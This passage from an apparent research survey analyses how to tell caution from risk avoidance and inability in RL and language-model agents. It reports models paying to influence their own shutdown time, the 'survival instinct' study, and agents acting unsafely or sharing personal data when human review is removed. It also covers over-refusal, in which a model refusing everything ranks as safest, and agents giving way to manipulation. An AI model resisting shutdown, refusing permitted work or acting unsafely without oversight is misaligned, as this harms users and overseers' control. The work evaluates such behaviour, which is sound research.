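| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1 | 66.2 | 75.7 | 48.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4 | 75.4 | 92.9 | 71.2 |

DReST reduced the payments, but all four models still paid in about two-thirds or more of their answers on the main test. The reduction might have come from DReST making every choice more random, but the controls count against that. The DReST models changed the shutdown time in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved the work at no cost, but in only 3% to 8% when it lowered the expected score as well. Randomness alone also could not push a rate from well above 50% to below it, as happened slightly with Granite and more clearly with Qwen.

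These controls are useful for any test of caution, because they show whether the policy still takes a good option. But a neutral model should give up some expected score to avoid influencing its shutdown, while a cautious, risk-neutral policy would accept the higher expected score.

### What a value network can show

Many agents have a value network as well as a policy, and an evaluator could check whether its estimates change with the sign. In full-episode returns, crossing should be worth 13 − 10.5p and staying 11. If the agent acts well, the value of the position in front of the bridge is the larger of the two. It falls from 13 to 11 as p rises to 0.19 and is flat after that, so it is the same at a hazard of 0.2 as at 0.5. For a policy that always stays, the correct value is 11 at every hazard. The evaluator therefore needs the estimated value of crossing.

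*VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) reports a fatal episode in a grid with lava. The estimated value of the position just before the agent stepped into the lava reached 0.760, because the agent could still step away. The value of the fatal step itself fell from 0.109 early in training to −0.007 later, so the network had learned about the danger even though the position's value did not show it.

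The average predicted return can also hide a danger that the network represents. *RACER* (2024) trained several networks to predict the whole range of possible returns for a fast off-road car. Before one failure, only some of the networks predicted that a failure was possible. The mean predicted return stayed fairly high, while the mean of the worst predicted outcomes fell sharply.

Measuring the gap between the values of different actions cannot replace these tests. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) notes that when a collision is about to happen, all actions may have similar values because none can prevent it. A measure based on the gap would then classify a very dangerous situation as unimportant.

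Some agents have a safety critic, a separate network that estimates the probability of failure. The one in *Learning to be Safe* (2020) estimates the chance of a future failure after each action, but gives less weight to more distant failures. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, a 0.5 chance of failure ten steps ahead would appear as about 0.17. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains its critic to overestimate the probability of failure so that the agent explores carefully. A reading above zero at a safe bridge could therefore come from this training. How a reading changes with the sign is more informative than its level.

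Even good estimates may not control behaviour. Vo and Phung found that around the moment of harm, the parts of their robot models that process images and language changed more than usual, while the parts that produce movements responded less. Controlling for motion and other visible changes reduced the effect near the harm to about a third, so much of it was probably a response to on-screen motion. In the bridge task, if a network assigned a value of 13 to a safe crossing but the policy stayed, the information would exist somewhere in the agent. We would still need the crossing rate to tell what the agent does with it.

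### When a safe bridge is unfamiliar

A policy may refuse a safe bridge only because it has never seen one. If every sign in training showed 0.2 or more, the policy gained no reward from reading the number with the original coins. Refusing at p = 0 may then reflect missing experience, and calling it a general avoidance of risk might seem unfair.

The refusal still contradicts any claim that the policy will take safe gains in new places, and anyone who wants to use it there needs to know that. But it doesn't show why the policy stayed, because a policy would stay whether it had never learned what a low number means or had learned to avoid bridges after early deaths.

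The evaluator can reduce the problem by changing the reward instead of the hazard. If the coin is worth 20, a risk-neutral policy should cross at 0.3, a number it may have seen on the sign many times. This test requires the agent to have learned elsewhere to recognise valuable coins, and a risk-averse policy might still refuse to cross. A harmless change to the near side, such as a new colour, is a useful control. If the agent also stops collecting the first coin after this change, it is probably responding badly to anything new.

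To help identify the cause, the evaluator could train a copy of the agent for a while, starting it on safe bridges so that it gains the missing experience. The evaluator would then measure how often the copy crosses from the usual starting point. If it soon crosses at p = 0 but still refuses at p = 0.5, missing experience is a good explanation for the original refusal. The original policy would still refuse, since only the copy was retrained.

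Mohammedalamen and colleagues' experiments suggest that unfamiliarity doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. Their conventional networks kept naming digits when shown clothing, and their conventional driving agents kept going at full speed when obstacles appeared on the road. These agents mostly continued to do what had earned rewards before, which for a policy trained only on dangerous bridges means staying. The cautious algorithm needed enough ordinary experience to show extra caution. In a version of the digit task with slightly noisy rewards, it showed none after training on 1% of the digits, because it had not learned that asking for help reliably earns a reward. With 10% of the digits, the caution appeared and was even stronger than with all of them.

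## The same distinction in language-model agents

A language model is trained on text about bridges, poison and warning signs before it controls a character in a game. A safe bridge should therefore be more familiar to it than to a policy trained only on dangerous bridges. The model may still refuse to cross for a bad reason, and an observer may mistake the refusal for good judgement.

A language-model agent reads its instructions and the latest observation, writes an action such as a command or a message, and reads the result before writing the next action. The agent is a policy, so the definitions of caution, risk avoidance and inability apply unchanged, as does the crossing-rate curve. An evaluator can sometimes change the hazard just by editing a sentence.

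Language-model agents usually have different incentives. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, point out that agents that search, write code or use tools mostly gather information and then commit to a decision, and that the usual training rewards only the final outcome. Such an agent earns no survival bonus. On the bridge, a risk-neutral policy without a bonus crosses at any hazard below 1, so a long run by a language-model agent needs another explanation. The agent may be checking carefully, lost, or unwilling to commit to a decision.

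### A treasure behind lethal poison

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of agents that compete for resources. In one experiment, the agent had to go north and collect a treasure within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version, while in the other the instructions warned that it crossed poison and that an agent stepping on the poison would "die soon".

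| Model | Compliance, safe path | Compliance, poison | Progress north, safe path | Progress north, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50% | 33.3% | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 12.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 33.3% | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 6.7 |
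| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 83.3% | 13.8 | 6.2 |

Four models complied in only a third of the poison trials. GPT-4o mini probably failed largely because it couldn't do the task reliably, since it complied in only half of the trials on the safe path. The other three always complied on the safe path, so they could walk north and were responding to the poison.

The agents' response could reflect either caution or risk avoidance. Masumori and Ikegami tested only one danger, near-certain death, and on a bridge with p = 1 the risk-neutral, risk-averse and risk-avoiding policies all stay. The safe version had no poison, so it resembles a road without a bridge more than a bridge whose sign shows 0. A poison that killed one agent in 100 would have distinguished the policies better.

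The samples are also small. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. Two successes in six trials are compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 78%.

Masumori and Ikegami treat the refusals as a threat to reliability and the full compliance of three larger models as stronger goal-directed behaviour. But the models that complied got only about half as far north as they did on the safe path, probably because the poison killed them. If they died before reaching the treasure, their compliance did nothing for the person who wanted it. An agent could not tell from the warning whether it could reach the treasure before the poison killed it.

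The "survival instinct" of the title is one of several possible explanations of the behaviour. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the models absorbed habits of self-preservation from human writing. A model might also take a warning of death in its instructions as a request to keep out, or continue the text as a story in which sensible characters avoid poison. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behaviour reflects real goals or pattern matching.

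A second experiment shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. Two agents started next to each other with little energy and no food in sight, and each could kill the other for its energy. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials, but only 16.7% when Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the model that it was a player in a simulation game. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in 50% of trials with or without the sentence. They take GPT-4o's drop as a hint that its aggression reflected a genuine instinct, but it could equally mean that the behaviour depended on how the model understood the scene. They did not try the sentence in the treasure task, so its effect on the refusals is unknown. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models.

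### Requests with and without a safe way to fulfil them

The treasure task has no case where the risk is present but the agent can still safely do what the user wants. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) built a test around this contrast in *AURA-Eval*. They started with 157 recordings of agents using software tools, in which an ordinary request led to an unintended risk. They cut each recording just before an important decision and asked the model under test to write the next thought and action. Adding variations gave them 1,249 items, which they used to test 20 models.

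Let F be the set of actions that would carry out the request and S the set of actions that would avoid the risk. An item has a safe path if

F ∩ S ≠ ∅

which means that at least one action does both. If the two sets don't overlap, the agent should refuse, ask for confirmation or suggest something else. Postponing the task or changing its outcome doesn't count as carrying out the request. The model under test never sees which kind of item it has.

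Three other language models judged by majority vote whether each action was safe. The table gives the range of unsafe-action rates within each group of models, with a hypothetical model added for comparison:

| Models | Unsafe actions, safe path exists | Unsafe actions, no safe path |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |
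| A model that refuses everything | 0% | 0% |

The last row shows why a low unsafe rate doesn't prove that a model is cautious. A refusal always counts as safe, so a model that refused every request would rank first in both columns. In the same way, the policy that avoids every bridge ranks first by episode length.

Shang and colleagues deal with this by also recording what kind of action the model chose. When a safe path existed, the frontier models rarely refused. They mostly carried out the request or gathered more information, and about 90% of those actions were safe. When no safe path existed, they most often proposed an alternative, in 26.7% to 31.0% of cases. Blanket refusal therefore doesn't explain their low unsafe rates. Their main weakness was that they acted unsafely in more than a quarter of the cases that called for holding back.

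Some smaller models had been tuned specifically for safety. They refused more often than the other open-weight models even when a safe path existed, which is closer to risk avoidance. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B rarely refused anything and often carried out requests that had no safe path.

The score for use of the sign at the bridge has a counterpart here:

P(carries out the request | safe path) − P(carries out the request | no safe path)

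A model that refuses every request and a model that obeys every request both score 0. The score would have to appear beside the unsafe rate, because a model can also carry out a request dangerously when a safe way is available.

Shang and colleagues also changed one feature of the danger at a time, which is like changing the number on the sign. In one example, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in one version and an intensive-care monitor in another. Removing the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect made the most difference. Of 86 cases that models had handled safely in the original version, they handled 45 (52%) unsafely after this change. When more people or systems were affected, they handled 14 of 78 such cases (18%) unsafely. A model may answer differently when asked twice, so chance probably accounts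 for some of these changes, but it would have to affect one set much more than the other to explain the gap.

A cautious agent should become more careful when nobody can catch its mistakes. But removing oversight sometimes changed other things besides the danger. In one case, models at first withheld customers' personal data from an outside party, but shared it once the user had approved this in advance and become unavailable. The models may have treated the approval as permission, and they could no longer ask the user.

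The models' written reasoning only partly predicted their actions. Models generally acted more safely when they had explicitly identified the risk, but about half of Llama 3.1 8B's actions were still unsafe after it had described the possible consequences. The language model in the mouse arena had shown a similar mismatch between its cautious words and its moves.

The judges were also imperfect, so differences of a few points between models mean little. A panel of five models agreed with human reviewers on 66 of 84 safety labels, and the panel of three was about as accurate overall. The gap between the two kinds of item is more reliable, since it appeared for all 20 models and persisted in the 408 most closely matched pairs.

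### Refusals that do not last

AURA-Eval covers one decision at a time, but an agent that makes the right decision once may give way later. *CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes this happening in a simulation of New York City. Each of 150 "Blue" agents tried to reach a destination, while 100 "Red" agents tried to talk them into passing billboards. The agents didn't know which group the others belonged to. Blue agents immediately rejected more than 90% of the Red agents' suggestions. Yet in an analysis of 1,500 episodes, Blue agents eventually fell for the manipulation in 84.6% of the episodes where they had at first rejected it.

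Sinha and colleagues trained the agents over ten rounds and sorted the Blue agents' journeys into four classes, according to whether they arrived and whether they visited a billboard. This separates safe arrivals from safe failures, such as when an agent never gets anywhere. The share of agents that arrived rose from 46.0% to 57.3% in the last round. The share that visited a billboard was lowest in the eighth round, at 70.7%. The billboard figure counts every visit, so it may include agents that had a billboard on their route.

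Two further measures address the possibility that the agents became safer by doing less. One is the length of the journey, together with its redundancy:

redundancy = steps taken / different places visited

An agent that shuttled between two places for 50 steps would have a redundancy of 25. Sinha and colleagues report that length and redundancy stayed "relatively stable" across the rounds. The other measure, over-refusal, is the share of helpful suggestions from fellow Blue agents that an agent did not follow. It fell, whereas it would have risen if the agents had become suspicious of everyone.

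This is reasonable evidence against general passivity, although neither measure is conclusive. Mean length could stay stable if some agents became quicker and others slower. Over-refusal also counts agents that ignored good advice because they already knew a better route. The share of agents that stayed safe but never arrived is a more direct measure, because it should rise if agents become more passive.

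### Asking too much, too little, or hedging

In a task that consists of gathering information, an evaluator can compare the length of an episode with the length it should have had. Murphy and Saenz did this with a small medical language model in three simulated clinical tasks. The model could ask about individual findings, such as a symptom or a test result, before it chose a treatment or another course of action. Its reward was

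R = U − 0.03n

where U is the value of the chosen action for the patient's true condition and n is the number of questions. Because the patients were simulated, the researchers could calculate exactly which questions an ideal policy would ask and when it would stop.

The penalty of 0.03 per question works like a negative survival bonus. A clinical agent can avoid further penalties by deciding early, just as an agent on the bridge can avoid a negative survival bonus by dying.

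Murphy and Saenz name several ways such an agent can go wrong. Premature commitment means acting before the agent has the findings it needs. Over-gathering means asking far more than the ideal policy would, particularly about patients at low risk. Hedging means overusing a middle option that works tolerably for common cases and avoids the correct high-stakes decision. Hedging is the closest of these to risk avoidance, and it doesn't necessarily make an episode long.

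One simulated patient with abdominal pain needed emergency treatment. The ideal policy asked four questions, ordered the treatment and earned a reward of 0.83. A model trained only on outcomes most often asked one question, admitted the patient to hospital and earned 0.17. Across all the diagnostic cases, this training raised the average reward from 0.251 to 0.285 and reduced the average number of questions from 2.5 to 1.8. The ideal policy asked about 3.9. On high-risk cases, the average reward fell from 0.160 to 0.098, but the test set contained only two such cases.

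Asking more questions did not always help. In another version, the researchers trained information gathering separately from the final decision. The model asked 4.4 questions at its best point in training and 5.0 at the end. For low-risk patients, the share of cases in which at least one of 12 attempts came close to the ideal reward fell from 48% to 4%, because the model kept asking questions when it should have stopped.

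A third experiment shows how easily an incentive to continue can change the length of an episode. During training for a dosing task, Murphy and Saenz added a credit of λ for each unit by which an answer reduced uncertainty about the patient. A useful question reduced it by about 0.33 units, so the credit covered the charge once λ exceeded 0.03/0.33, or about 0.09. They left the credit out of the final scores:

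| Credit (λ) | Mean number of questions | Episodes with one question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.40 | 91% | −0.012 |
| 0.03 | 1.24 | 93% | −0.010 |
| 0.1 | 2.67 | 62% | −0.036 |
| 0.2 | 4.10 | 31% | −0.091 |

The mean number of questions is misleading here. A credit of 0.1 seems about right by that measure, since the ideal policy asks 2.77 questions on average. But if every episode had at least one question, the 38% of episodes with more than one must have averaged about 5.4, in a task with only six findings to ask about. The same calculation gives about 5.4 with no credit and 5.5 with a credit of 0.2. A larger credit seems mainly to have changed how often the model went beyond its first question, and much less how many it then asked. A patient-by-patient comparison would be needed to show whether the long interviews went to the patients who needed them. Each setting also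 had just one training run.

### Agents that stay where they are

Evaluators don't have an ideal number of steps for most tasks, but they can still look at what an agent does during a long run. In *Mine Odyssey*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models visit landmarks in a set order in Minecraft copies of real places. They counted a "local stay" whenever an agent spent at least ten consecutive turns within one block of the same point.

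GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 85.6% of the 180 tasks, used 106 turns on average and spent 2.7% of them in local stays. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 26.7%, used 410 of the 500 turns allowed and spent 51.7% of them in local stays. During those stays, Gemini often went over the map, the menus and its screenshots again and again without setting off. An observer who saw only its long episodes and short distances might mistake this for caution.

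Inability is the better explanation. The researchers had set the game to its peaceful difficulty, which removes hostile monsters. A fall could still kill, but avoiding one doesn't require standing still for dozens of turns. Other models got stuck while moving. In a copy of the White House, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash recognised that a passage was blocked, then revisited the nearby rooms for 142.7 minutes until it ran out of steps. Astra found a way round from the same doorway in 2.4 minutes.

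Cao and colleagues also gave DeepSeek navigation aids that did not make the world any safer. Showing the model its position and a small local map raised its success rate by 6.1 percentage points, as one would expect if it had trouble finding its way. Painting the route on the ground lowered the rate by 2.8 points, so it apparently had other difficulties too.

When the world does contain danger, it helps to score survival separately from progress. In *ASIWorld*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 14 agents into a shared game for seven hours and scored them from 0 to 100 on survival, combat, building and crafting. Eight of the agents scored between 59.6 and 60.9 on survival, but their combat scores ranged from 2.5 to 31.4. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 60.9 on survival. Opus fought its way to the fifth floor and scored 31.4 on combat and 0 on building, while Astra reached the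 second floor, scored 8.5 on combat and built a complete house.

An agent could score low in combat because it avoids danger, lacks skill or spends its time on something else. Most agents filled no more than two of their five equipment slots, and staying out of the deeper floors may be good judgement for a character without armour. Lin and colleagues ran the game only once, and they note that an agent could choose different activities in another run. To separate the explanations, an evaluator could start each agent at the dungeon entrance with full equipment and vary the strength of the monsters inside.
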